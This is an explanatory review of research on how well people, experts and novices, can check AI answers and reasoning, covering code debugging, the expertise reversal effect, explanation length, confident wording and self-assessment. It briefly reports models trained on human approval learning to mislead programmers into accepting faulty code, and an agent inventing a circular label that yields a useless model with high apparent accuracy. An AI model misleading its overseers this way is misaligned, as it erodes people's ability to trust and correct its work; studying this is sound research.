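Participants never had to decide whether a program was correct. Their instructions told them to debug it, so they knew it was flawed. The website scored each submission, and people could stop once their program passed all the hidden tests. They were therefore unlikely to mistake a bad program for a good one because of an attractive layout. Wen and colleagues also say they did not test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

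People have to rely more on their own judgment when nobody tells them that a fault remains. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three AI tools in an experiment with 18 people. One tool solved each task in a single run, and the other two split the work into parts that people could inspect and edit. One task was to list the five highest-rated Nivea products, and the AI overlooked some of the brand's sub-brands.

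Participants felt more in control with the split tools and said checking was easier. But across all the tools, they declared 31 of the 108 tasks finished while a fault remained: 13 with the ordinary tool, and 10 and 8 with the two split tools. The difference was not significant (p = 0.606), but the study was too small to rule out a slight benefit from the split tools. Participants relied mainly on their own knowledge of programming to check the code, and one said "you have to know how to code".

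An older experiment without AI looked at code review, in which programmers check proposed changes for faults before accepting them. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) planted three faults in changes to a Pac-Man-like game and recruited 28 professional developers and students to review them. Half saw all the changes in one bundle, and the other half saw them split into two sets.

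The first group found 20 of 42 possible faults and the second found 17, which is no real difference. However, reviewers raised six false alarms on the bundled changes and only one on the separated ones (p = 0.03). Lim and colleagues found the opposite with the subproblem format, where readers raised more false alarms about correct reasoning. But di Biase and colleagues separated largely unrelated changes, so reviewers lost nothing by reading them separately, whereas the steps of an argument depend on one another.

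Even small pieces of code can be hard to judge. An assertion is a line stating something that should be true at that point in a program, such as that a total is not negative. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, but were about equally confident in both. Explanations in words gave no overall benefit.

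Descriptions can also affect whether people use code at all. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers an AI's solution to a LeetCode problem, with or without AI-written comments. The comments significantly influenced how closely people's own submissions resembled the AI's code, regardless of expertise. This measures adoption, so it doesn't show whether the comments led to better or worse decisions.

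Being able to run the code doesn't fully protect programmers either. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on a stand-in for human approval made programmers more likely to accept its faulty programs, even though they could write and run their own tests.

### When the program runs and the analysis is still wrong

Contest problems come with tests that someone else has written. In much professional work, a person has to decide what counts as a correct result, and a program can run without errors and still give a wrong one.

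Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. In the researchers' trials, an agent working from the instructions alone invented a label for leavers, then predicted that label from the same measurements it was based on. For example, an agent might define leavers as people who attend few meetings, then predict who leaves from the number of meetings they attend. The resulting model has a measured accuracy of about 90% or more, but it is no use for predicting who will actually leave.

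Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 made this mistake. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. Those with more data science expertise more often split up the problem themselves and questioned the agent's assumptions, though they often finished less. The study is small and observational, and Ma and colleagues present its findings as hypotheses for further research.

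In the contest experiment, a model split the program for people of both skill levels, whereas participants in this study mostly had to decide how to divide the work, and doing that well was part of the expertise. A helpful split would have included asking where the label for leavers came from. Someone who did not know to ask this could have approved every other step, run the program without an error, and submitted a useless model.

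## Why the same explanation can help novices and hinder experts

Splitting faulty programs into parts helped experts and non-experts about equally. But researchers who study teaching have found that guidance can help beginners yet leave people who already know the subject learning less than they would have without it. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) named this pattern in *The expertise reversal effect*.

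### Following the same people as they learned

*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) describes an experiment that Kalyuga published with Chandler and Sweller in 1998. Trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams, either with explanatory text embedded in the drawing or with no text. The researchers compared the two formats, gave everyone the same intensive training, and compared the formats again with more complex material.

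At first, trainees given diagrams with text learned much more than those given bare diagrams. This advantage shrank after training, and after further training the group with bare diagrams did better and found the material easier. Because the researchers followed the same trainees, differences in age or background can't explain the reversal, though they could explain the difference between tutors and crowdworkers.

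The table gives results from this experiment and two others that Kalyuga reviews. Each figure is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores. A positive figure means the format with more support worked better.

| Comparison | Beginners | More advanced learners |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams with text or without: operation and troubleshooting | +1.67 | −0.44 |
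| Wiring diagrams with text or without: finding faults | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Word definitions inside a text or in a glossary at the end | +0.30 | −0.53 |
| Geometry taught by worked examples or by solving problems | +1.20 | −0.36 |

Beginners benefited more in the wiring experiment than they usually do. In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 results from 60 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers, more support raised the scores of people with little prior knowledge by 0.505 standard deviations and lowered the scores of people with a lot by 0.428. If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with more support would beat about 69% of beginners with less, and the average advanced learner with less support would beat about 67% of those with more.

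### Why extra guidance takes effort

Take this worked solution to the equation 3(x − 4) + 5 = 2x + 1:

1. Multiply out the parentheses: 3x − 12 + 5 = 2x + 1.
2. Combine the numbers on the left: 3x − 7 = 2x + 1.
3. Subtract 2x from both sides: x − 7 = 1.
4. Add 7 to both sides: x = 8.

A beginner has to keep track of the symbols, the rules and the goal all at once. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few unfamiliar items. Without guidance, beginners use much of that room to try moves that lead nowhere. A worked solution shows the next move, so the beginner can concentrate on why it is allowed.

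Someone fluent in algebra has stored the whole pattern in long-term memory and can treat it as a single item. She collects the terms of a linear equation in her head and gets x = 1 + 12 − 5 = 8, without the −7 that appears in the written solution. If she reads that solution, she has to work out how its steps match hers, and Kalyuga argues that this takes up mental capacity she could have used to learn something new.

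This drawback should matter less if she can skip the solution. The university students in the glossary experiments may have done better with definitions at the end because they could ignore the ones they didn't need, which is harder to do with text inside a diagram.

Overload may be only one of the causes. Kalyuga also discusses a study by McNamara and colleagues, in which knowledgeable readers answered harder questions better after reading a science text with fewer explanations. McNamara and colleagues thought the gaps in the text made these readers think more actively. The fuller version still helped all readers answer questions about what the text stated.

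Advanced learners can also benefit from support when the material is difficult enough. Lee and colleagues used a simulation to teach middle-school students about gases. One version showed only words and numbers, and the other added pictures, such as a burner for temperature. When students had to consider two quantities together, the pictures helped those with little science knowledge and hindered those with more. With three quantities, the pictures helped both groups.

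Breaking material into parts can also help beginners and hinder more experienced learners. Pollock and colleagues taught some people the elements of a topic separately before showing how they fit together, and taught others the whole topic from the start. On questions that required relating several elements, beginners did better when they had seen the parts first (+0.86 and +1.13 in two pairs of experiments). More experienced learners gained almost nothing in one pair (+0.11) and did worse in the other (−0.56). But the beginners eventually saw how the parts fit together, unlike a reader who approves the subclaims of the horse proof one at a time.

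### From learning to judging an answer

The teaching experiments measured what people had learned, and the guidance was normally correct. But a person judging an AI's answer may not need to learn anything, and the AI's reasoning may be wrong.

Suppose the 4 had not been multiplied by 3 in the first line of the algebra solution, so that it read 3x − 4 + 5 = 2x + 1. The remaining steps, done correctly, would then give x = 0. The beginner, who relies on the solution to know what to do next, may follow it to the wrong answer. The fluent reader has already found x = 8, so she looks for the step where the solution differs from hers. Comparing the solution with her own knowledge took effort that got in the way of learning, but here it lets her catch the error.

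So the expertise reversal effect doesn't apply directly to AI reasoning. It offers a reason why experts might find the reasoning tiresome, or do better with only the answer when the AI is right. But it doesn't imply that beginners will notice when the AI is wrong, and a beginner who learns from a faulty solution may learn its mistakes.

Education researchers have also studied solutions that contain mistakes. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combines results from 42 papers that compare studying such solutions with studying correct ones or solving problems. But these studies, too, measure how much people learn, whereas a person supervising an AI has to notice an error that nobody has pointed out.

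"Expertise" also has a narrow meaning in this research. Kalyuga uses it to mean fluency at one kind of task, and remarks that even preschool children can be experts at some paper-folding tasks. In this sense, trainees who have practiced wiring diagrams for a few weeks may be experts, like a physician facing a routine case. A physician facing a rare disease may have no stored pattern that fits, and could benefit from guidance much as a beginner would.

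If the effect carries over, displayed reasoning should help novices and hinder experts, most clearly on cases the experts find routine. In the dermatology study, explanations in words gave laypeople their best results and physicians their worst, but the physicians' shortfall was not significant. The radiologists did best with a chain of thought, which goes against the prediction unless their cases were hard enough that even specialists needed support.

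### When checking costs less than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of working on a problem against the risk of copying the AI. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

One experiment used mazes, which require no special knowledge. Participants had to pick the correct exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

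A hypothetical calculation shows why the size of the maze should matter. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to someone, and she is right 95% of the time whether she solves the maze herself or checks a highlighted path. Solving a small maze takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point, solving a large one takes effort equivalent to losing 4, and checking a highlighted path takes effort equivalent to losing 1.

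| Strategy | Small maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the AI | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Solve the maze | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 |
| Check the highlighted path | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 |

She does the work on the small maze whether or not she sees a path, but on the large one she copies the AI unless a path makes checking easy. If a right answer were worth 50 points, solving even the large maze would be better than copying (47.5 − 4 = 43.5, compared with 40).

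The experiments mostly fit this reasoning. In the first, 340 crowdworkers solved mazes on grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance on the AI in the largest mazes but not in the smallest. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but didn't find one, so people may check the AI's answer only when checking is much easier than solving the maze themselves.

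In later experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. People could easily follow a highlighted path, but they had to trace a list of directions such as "left, up, right" onto the maze. Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance, and people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or came with harder mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues report a total of 731 participants for the five studies, but the sizes they list for each add up to 1,156, presumably because some studies share data.

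The mazes require no expertise by design, since anyone can see a line cross a wall. The algebra answer is also easy to check. Substituting x = 0 gives −7 on the left side of the equation and 1 on the right, so the answer must be wrong. A beginner who can't solve the equation could do this in seconds, if he knows that substitution tests an answer. A layperson reading a skin diagnosis has no such test, and the effort of checking may not be his main obstacle.

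### When the reader has nothing to check against

In the calculation above, checking was worthwhile partly because it raised accuracy from 80% to 95%. If a reader can't tell a sound explanation from a faulty one, checking doesn't make him more accurate, so even a small effort is wasted. Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve people's reliance on AI only when they let people verify that the AI's answer is correct.

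Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found some support for this idea. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. Each participant judged five of these with the AI's help.

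The biographies differed in how clearly they pointed to one profession. The researchers measured this by having participants classify some of them without AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% choose the same profession, the score is 0.5.

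On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's wrong suggestions less often than people who saw only the suggestions. The benefit faded as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights seemed to make people agree slightly more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly with decisions people could easily make themselves.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The difficulty of the biographies significantly changed how highlights affected agreement with wrong suggestions (p = 0.039), but not how they affected accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, highlights had no significant effect in any group. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights did worse than people with no AI, so the highlights removed only part of the harm from the wrong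 suggestions.

The measure also reflects how much people agree, not how much they know, because a biography that most people misjudge in the same way counts as easy. Every participant had at least an undergraduate degree, and the researchers did not compare experts with novices. We can therefore only infer that a case with several plausible answers for a novice may have only one for an expert, who could then use the explanation to catch a mistake.

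Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin that comes closer to testing the effect of knowledge. The experiment used two tasks, and participants knew more about one than the other. Explanations of how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction improved people's reliance on the AI in the more familiar task but not in the other.

In 2019, before language models could write fluent explanations, Feng and Boyd-Graber paired trivia experts and novices with a computer teammate in a quiz game. The computer explained its guesses in three ways, including by highlighting words in the question. Comparing experts with novices tests the effect of expertise more directly than varying the difficulty of the task, but short highlights may affect readers differently from written arguments.

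### Written logic and visual puzzles

The experiments by Cohen and colleagues show how much the material can matter. In one, 100 people solved visual puzzles by finding the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the missing panel. Another used the law-school admission questions, which test logic. The AI was right on 60% of the items in both.

| What people saw | Visual puzzles | Written logic |
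|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% right | not tested |
| Answer only | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | between 53.5% and 60.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer more than doubled accuracy, but none of the additions to that answer made a significant difference. On the logic questions, people who saw a language model's explanation were 24 points more accurate than those who saw only the answer. They also did better than the AI alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes.

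Both accounts can explain this. A logic question states its premises in words, so a reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with the question. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, and the reader has to match those words back to the shapes, so checking it takes a lot of effort. Checking may also be impossible for someone who can't see the rule, and people working alone solved only about a quarter of these puzzles.

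The result for logic fits poorly with the cost-benefit account, though. Vasconcelos and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used the same kind of questions, because reading an explanation took about as much effort as answering the question. Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit anyway. Newer explanations may be easier to check, but Cohen and colleagues did not measure effort in a way that would show this.

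We also can't attribute the contrast entirely to the material. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the visual puzzles, so their quality may have differed. On the logic questions, the language model's explanations worked much better than the experts', which shows that wording or content matters even when the task is the same.

People corrected the AI's errors about three times as often on the logic questions as on the visual puzzles, but they rated their understanding of the language-model explanations only slightly higher, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.1.

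### Findings that separate the accounts

Explanations helped with hard mazes and easy biographies, and these results are compatible because the two tasks are hard in different ways. A larger maze takes longer to solve, but it still has one clear answer, and a person can still see where a path crosses a wall. A more ambiguous biography has several plausible answers however long a person studies it, which leaves the reader without a way to test the AI's suggestion.

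If people overrely on AI because checking its answers is too much trouble, paying them more for right answers should make them do so less. It did in the maze tasks, where everyone could check the answers. But in the study by Jain and colleagues, wrong AI verdicts with reasoning still misled fact-checking crowdworkers when they were offered a large bonus. They probably had trouble judging the reasoning, although a bigger bonus might have had more effect.

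These results suggest that readers first need some way to test the explanation, and that the effort involved then affects whether they test it. Expertise can help a person recognize a faulty step and check the explanation faster. But it also makes the explanation less necessary, because an expert may be able to solve the problem herself just as fast.

Only the expertise reversal effect would explain why seeing an AI's reasoning might hurt experts even when the AI is right. A study could test this by comparing answers shown with and without reasoning, using cases that the AI gets right and that are routine enough for experts to have a stored pattern. The closest evidence comes from the radiologists, who accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when they saw a chain of thought.

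## Length, fluency and confident tone as reasons to trust

A reader who can't test an explanation may decide whether to believe it by how long it is, how easily it reads or how confident its tone is. She can judge all of these without knowing the subject.

People can mistake the ease of taking in a text, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign that it is true or that they understand it. Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when its color stood out clearly from the background. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so the ease of reading an AI's explanation may be as poor a sign of its truth as the color of the text.

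Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion also covers length. People judge an argument by its quality when they are able and motivated to assess it, and otherwise rely more on cues such as the number of arguments. In their 1984 experiment, the number of arguments mattered more to readers with little stake in the topic, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to readers with a large stake. That experiment varied motivation, so the theory's prediction about expertise needs a separate test.

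Extra words or a more confident tone, without better content, should make novices accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The effect on experts should be smaller because they can assess the content. But an expert who is tired or in a hurry may rely on the same cues as a novice.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people recruited online to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be right. The questions covered trivia or were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and each answer came with an explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants did not see those probabilities.

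The model's confidence was a much better guide to whether an answer was right than people's estimates were. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, GPT-3.5 was more confident in the right one 75% of the time. People who read its explanations gave the right one a higher estimate only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for the two other models were similar.

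People also overestimated the AI's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the two models got only 50% and 55% of them right. People who expected the models to do as well as they do on ordinary questions would have guessed too high.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons (a Bayes factor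 over 100).

The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure as before, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. But the researchers also varied how confident the wording was, regardless of whether the answer was right. This would have made people's estimates less accurate at every length and could have hidden a small benefit. The longer versions also contained more reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

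### Confident wording and welcome verdicts

In the same experiment, wording strongly affected people's confidence in an answer. For all three models, confidence was lowest when the model wrote that it was not sure and highest when it wrote that it was sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

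Telling a model to sound unsure can also change what it argues. One question used by Steyvers and colleagues asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 gave this answer but added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who knows some physics could dismiss this doubt, but one who doesn't might reject the right answer because of it.

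Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this problem by changing only individual words, such as "possibly" or "definitely". Each of their 800 crowdworkers saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The reasoning was sound in some cases, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied whether the verdict matched the label in an existing collection of moral judgments.

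The table shows how often people said the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported more errors when the verdict contradicted the label, which was usually when they disagreed with the verdict. Reports rose by about 24 percentage points on average across the three kinds of planted error, but they also rose by 23 points when there was no planted error. These verdicts made people more suspicious but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

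People also tended to trust a system more when they agreed with its verdict, with a correlation of 0.82 across all the cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average trust rating of 3.02 to systems that reached a matching verdict with the help of an invented detail, but only 1.97 to systems that reasoned soundly to a contradicting verdict.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. But these averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound and reporting an error was a mistake. They show that confident wording made people less willing to report errors, but not that it made them worse at detecting them.

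Confident wording did not significantly change agreement or trust, which seems to conflict with the large effects of phrases such as "I am certain". People judging a moral question usually have their own opinion, whereas someone who doesn't know the answer to a trivia question has little besides the wording to judge it by. A few hedges scattered through an argument are also easier to overlook than "I'm not sure" at the start.

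Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and people reported them in only 39% of cases. Those who missed an error of any kind trusted the system about as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when the researchers had GPT-5.2 examine reasoning from six AI models. Expertise might help most with these errors, because a reader has to know which steps should be there. But specialists can overlook gaps too. In the radiology experiment, radiologists often repeated the first diagnosis on GPT-4's ranked list when it was wrong, possibly because a list of five diagnoses made the search look complete.

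### The look of worked reasoning

Text can also persuade by looking like the work of someone solving a problem. Palod and colleagues tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. They recruited high school graduates, who knew the basics but probably could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

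| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Explanation written afterwards to defend the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept wrong answers more often than they did when shown the answer alone, and the increase was just 3.8 points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so a difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7 points. Both that increase and the 7.3-point drop with arguments on both sides could therefore be due to chance, although Si and colleagues found that two-sided arguments made people less likely to be misled in fact-checking when the ordinary explanation was wrong.

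Fluency does not explain these results well. Participants found the raw chain the least helpful display, but it raised acceptance of right answers as much as the polished explanation did. The raw chain was also much longer than the summary, and people accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw it. Length could explain this, but the differences are again small enough to be due to chance.

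People's sense that the reasoning was helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they rated the raw chain as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. People gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

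Other research suggests that the content of an explanation can offset its tendency to make people rely on the AI more. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the dermatology study, by contrast, written explanations that specialists had rated poor could still persuade laypeople.

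### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can support a right answer and still teach the reader something false. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. The AI named the right style every time, but for one group its explanations described features of a different style. Participants sorted six photographs alone, 12 with the help assigned to their group, and six more alone. They then described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

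| Help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change from first test | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

The results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that incorrect explanations damage people's ability to do the task and to reason about it later. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored about 9 points lower when working alone than those who had seen correct ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.085), and they had still improved by 11 points since the first test. Their descriptions of the styles scored lowest, but significantly lower only than the answer-only group's (p = 0.046).

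The researchers also point out that accuracy fell once the AI's help ended. But everyone who had been getting right answers from the AI lost that advantage, and the additional fall was almost the same with incorrect explanations as with none. The study took about 15 minutes on average, so it can't show that any harm lasts.

The study suggests that people trust an answer somewhat more when it comes with an explanation, even an incorrect one. Average trust was almost the same with incorrect explanations as with correct ones (47.1% and 48.8% on the researchers' scale), and a little lower with only the answer (44.7%). An architect would probably notice that the incorrect explanations had mixed up the styles, but the researchers did not recruit people with any particular background.

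### Are experts less affected?

None of these experiments compared people with different levels of tested knowledge, so the prediction about expertise remains untested. Park and colleagues did not measure expertise at all, and it is hard to say who would count as an expert on their moral questions.

Steyvers and colleagues asked people how well they expected to do on each subject. Those who expected to get more than half the questions right were not significantly better at telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones (60% compared with 58% on the measure above). But these were laypeople rating themselves, and the comparison doesn't show whether length or tone affected the two groups differently.

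Palod and colleagues grouped their results by whether people said they knew how to solve each problem. When people said they could not solve it, 46.7% of their judgments were correct with the answer alone and 58.9% with the raw chain. When they said they knew the answer immediately, 80.0% were correct with the answer alone and 63.6% with the raw chain. This looks like the expertise reversal effect and goes against the idea that reasoning only makes novices more trusting. However, some percentages for familiar problems may come from as few as 11 judgments, and people who said they knew the answer did about as well with a summary as with no reasoning.

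Experts can respond to length. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested 458 people who had reviewed papers, or overseen reviewers, for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers padded ten reviews of papers in the participants' areas from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by repeating the summary or copying the paper's abstract. Each participant rated either an original or a padded review.

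The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among the detailed ratings, padding most increased the score for covering everything a review should (by 0.83 points on a five-point scale), although it was meant to add nothing useful. The overall score rose by 0.58 points among ordinary reviewers and 0.39 among those who oversaw them, but this gap is too uncertain to show that seniority makes reviewers less susceptible. The experiment included no laypeople, so we also can't tell whether expertise reduced the effect. The participants were judging other people's reviews and may have read them less closely than they would check an answer they had to use.

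Technical vocabulary could even persuade experts more than novices. A sentence full of medical terms is easier for a physician to read than for a patient, so the physician may be more likely to mistake its fluency for truth. Correct use of the terms may also suggest that the writer is a competent colleague. The same terms might impress a patient, or make the text so hard to follow that he trusts it less. Oppenheimer found in 2006 that needlessly long words made readers think less highly of a writer.

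Testing this would require explanations of both right and wrong answers, each in several versions with the same content but different lengths or vocabulary. Experts and novices, identified by a knowledge test, would then judge them. If surface features mainly affect novices, padding a wrong answer should increase its acceptance more among novices than among experts.

### When length and confidence are useful evidence

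Relying on a cue is reasonable if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and sounds sure about 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it sounds sure about 78, of which 72 (92%) are right, and unsure about 22, of which 8 (36%) are right.

If the AI also sounded sure about 90% of its wrong answers, a confident answer would have the same 80% chance of being right as any other. Readers couldn't use its tone to judge whether an answer was right, however persuasive they found it.

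Tone could become more useful if it matched the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgments from their second experiment where the wording did match. People's estimates in this selection were closer to the model's true accuracy than those in the first experiment, and they better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The simulation used existing data, so the benefit still needs a direct test.

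But people did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the wording matched. They were better at telling when the AI was likely to be wrong, but did not know enough to find the right answer themselves. Such a warning would help more if they could look up the answer or ask a specialist.

In human writing, specific detail may be a better sign of knowledge than length. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, gave 100 people trivia tests and asked them to describe pictures on the same subjects. There was no clear evidence that those who knew more wrote more words. But people who scored above 90% made about three times as many specific statements as those who scored below 50%. Some specific statements were wrong. For example, one participant claimed that Stephen King wrote *Jurassic Park*.

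Bower and colleagues also cite research by Toma and D'Angelo in which people could distinguish doctors' advice from laypeople's by word length. Specific details and technical terms can be useful cues because a person usually needs some knowledge to produce them, but a language model can produce them just as easily in support of a wrong answer.

Training may make these cues even less reliable. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that because people prefer longer, more detailed explanations, models trained on human preferences learn to write explanations that are too convincing. If a model writes at length whether it is right or wrong, length doesn't help the reader judge whether an answer is correct.

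People can therefore reasonably rely on an AI's tone when tests have shown that its confidence matches its accuracy on similar questions, and when a mistake would matter less than the effort of checking. Tone could be enough to settle a bet about a film, but not to decide whether to see a doctor about a mole, even if the system is usually right when it sounds sure.

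## Whether novices know when they cannot judge

Someone who can't tell whether an AI is right about a mole can still see a doctor, but only if she realizes she can't tell. This takes metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Psychologists measure two aspects of it that are easy to confuse.

Metacognitive bias is how far people over- or underestimate their own performance. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge ten AI answers and get six judgments right. Ana is 80% confident in all ten, so she overestimates herself by 20 points. Because her confidence never varies, she can't use it to tell which four are wrong. Ben is 95% confident in his six right judgments and 65% confident in the other four. His average is 83%, so he is slightly more overconfident than Ana, but his sensitivity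 is perfect. If he asks a specialist about the four he is least sure of, he can correct every mistake.

### A missing skill can hide itself

A student who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms will get 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. If he checks his work with the same rule, he will get 2/5 again and approve an AI's solution that makes the same mistake. He might notice that 2/5 is less than 1/2, which is impossible for this sum, but he would need to know something else about fractions to do so.

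Kruger and Dunning argued in 1999 that people with little skill often lack the means to see how little they have. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that the bottom quarter of students in Kruger and Dunning's research placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. Psychologists now use the term Dunning-Kruger effect for the tendency of low performers to overestimate themselves and high performers to underestimate themselves.

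Complete ignorance can be easier to notice than partial ignorance. A man who reads no Japanese knows that he can't proofread a Japanese contract. But if an AI explains the contract in plain English, he can follow every sentence and may feel able to judge it, although he knows no more Japanese or contract law than before.

Some researchers, including Gignac and Zajenkowski, have argued that the Dunning-Kruger effect may be a statistical artifact. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile and the top quarter about the 88th. If everyone placed themselves at the 62nd, the bottom quarter would be 50 points too high and the top quarter 26 points too low, even though both had equally little insight into their own ability. Luck adds to the pattern through regression to the mean, because people who score badly on an off day will seem to overestimate themselves even if they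 judge their usual ability correctly.

In reply, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) cites large replications by Ehrlinger and colleagues and by Jansen and colleagues. Replication alone doesn't rule out a statistical artifact, which would also appear every time. A stronger reply is that Jansen and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for luck and general optimism, and low scorers still seemed worse at telling whether each of their answers was right. Luck in the total score can't easily explain this difference in sensitivity.

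### Self-assessment with an AI's help

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with ChatGPT. The participants got about three more problems right than an earlier sample without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which had its own no-AI group and paid people for judging themselves accurately.

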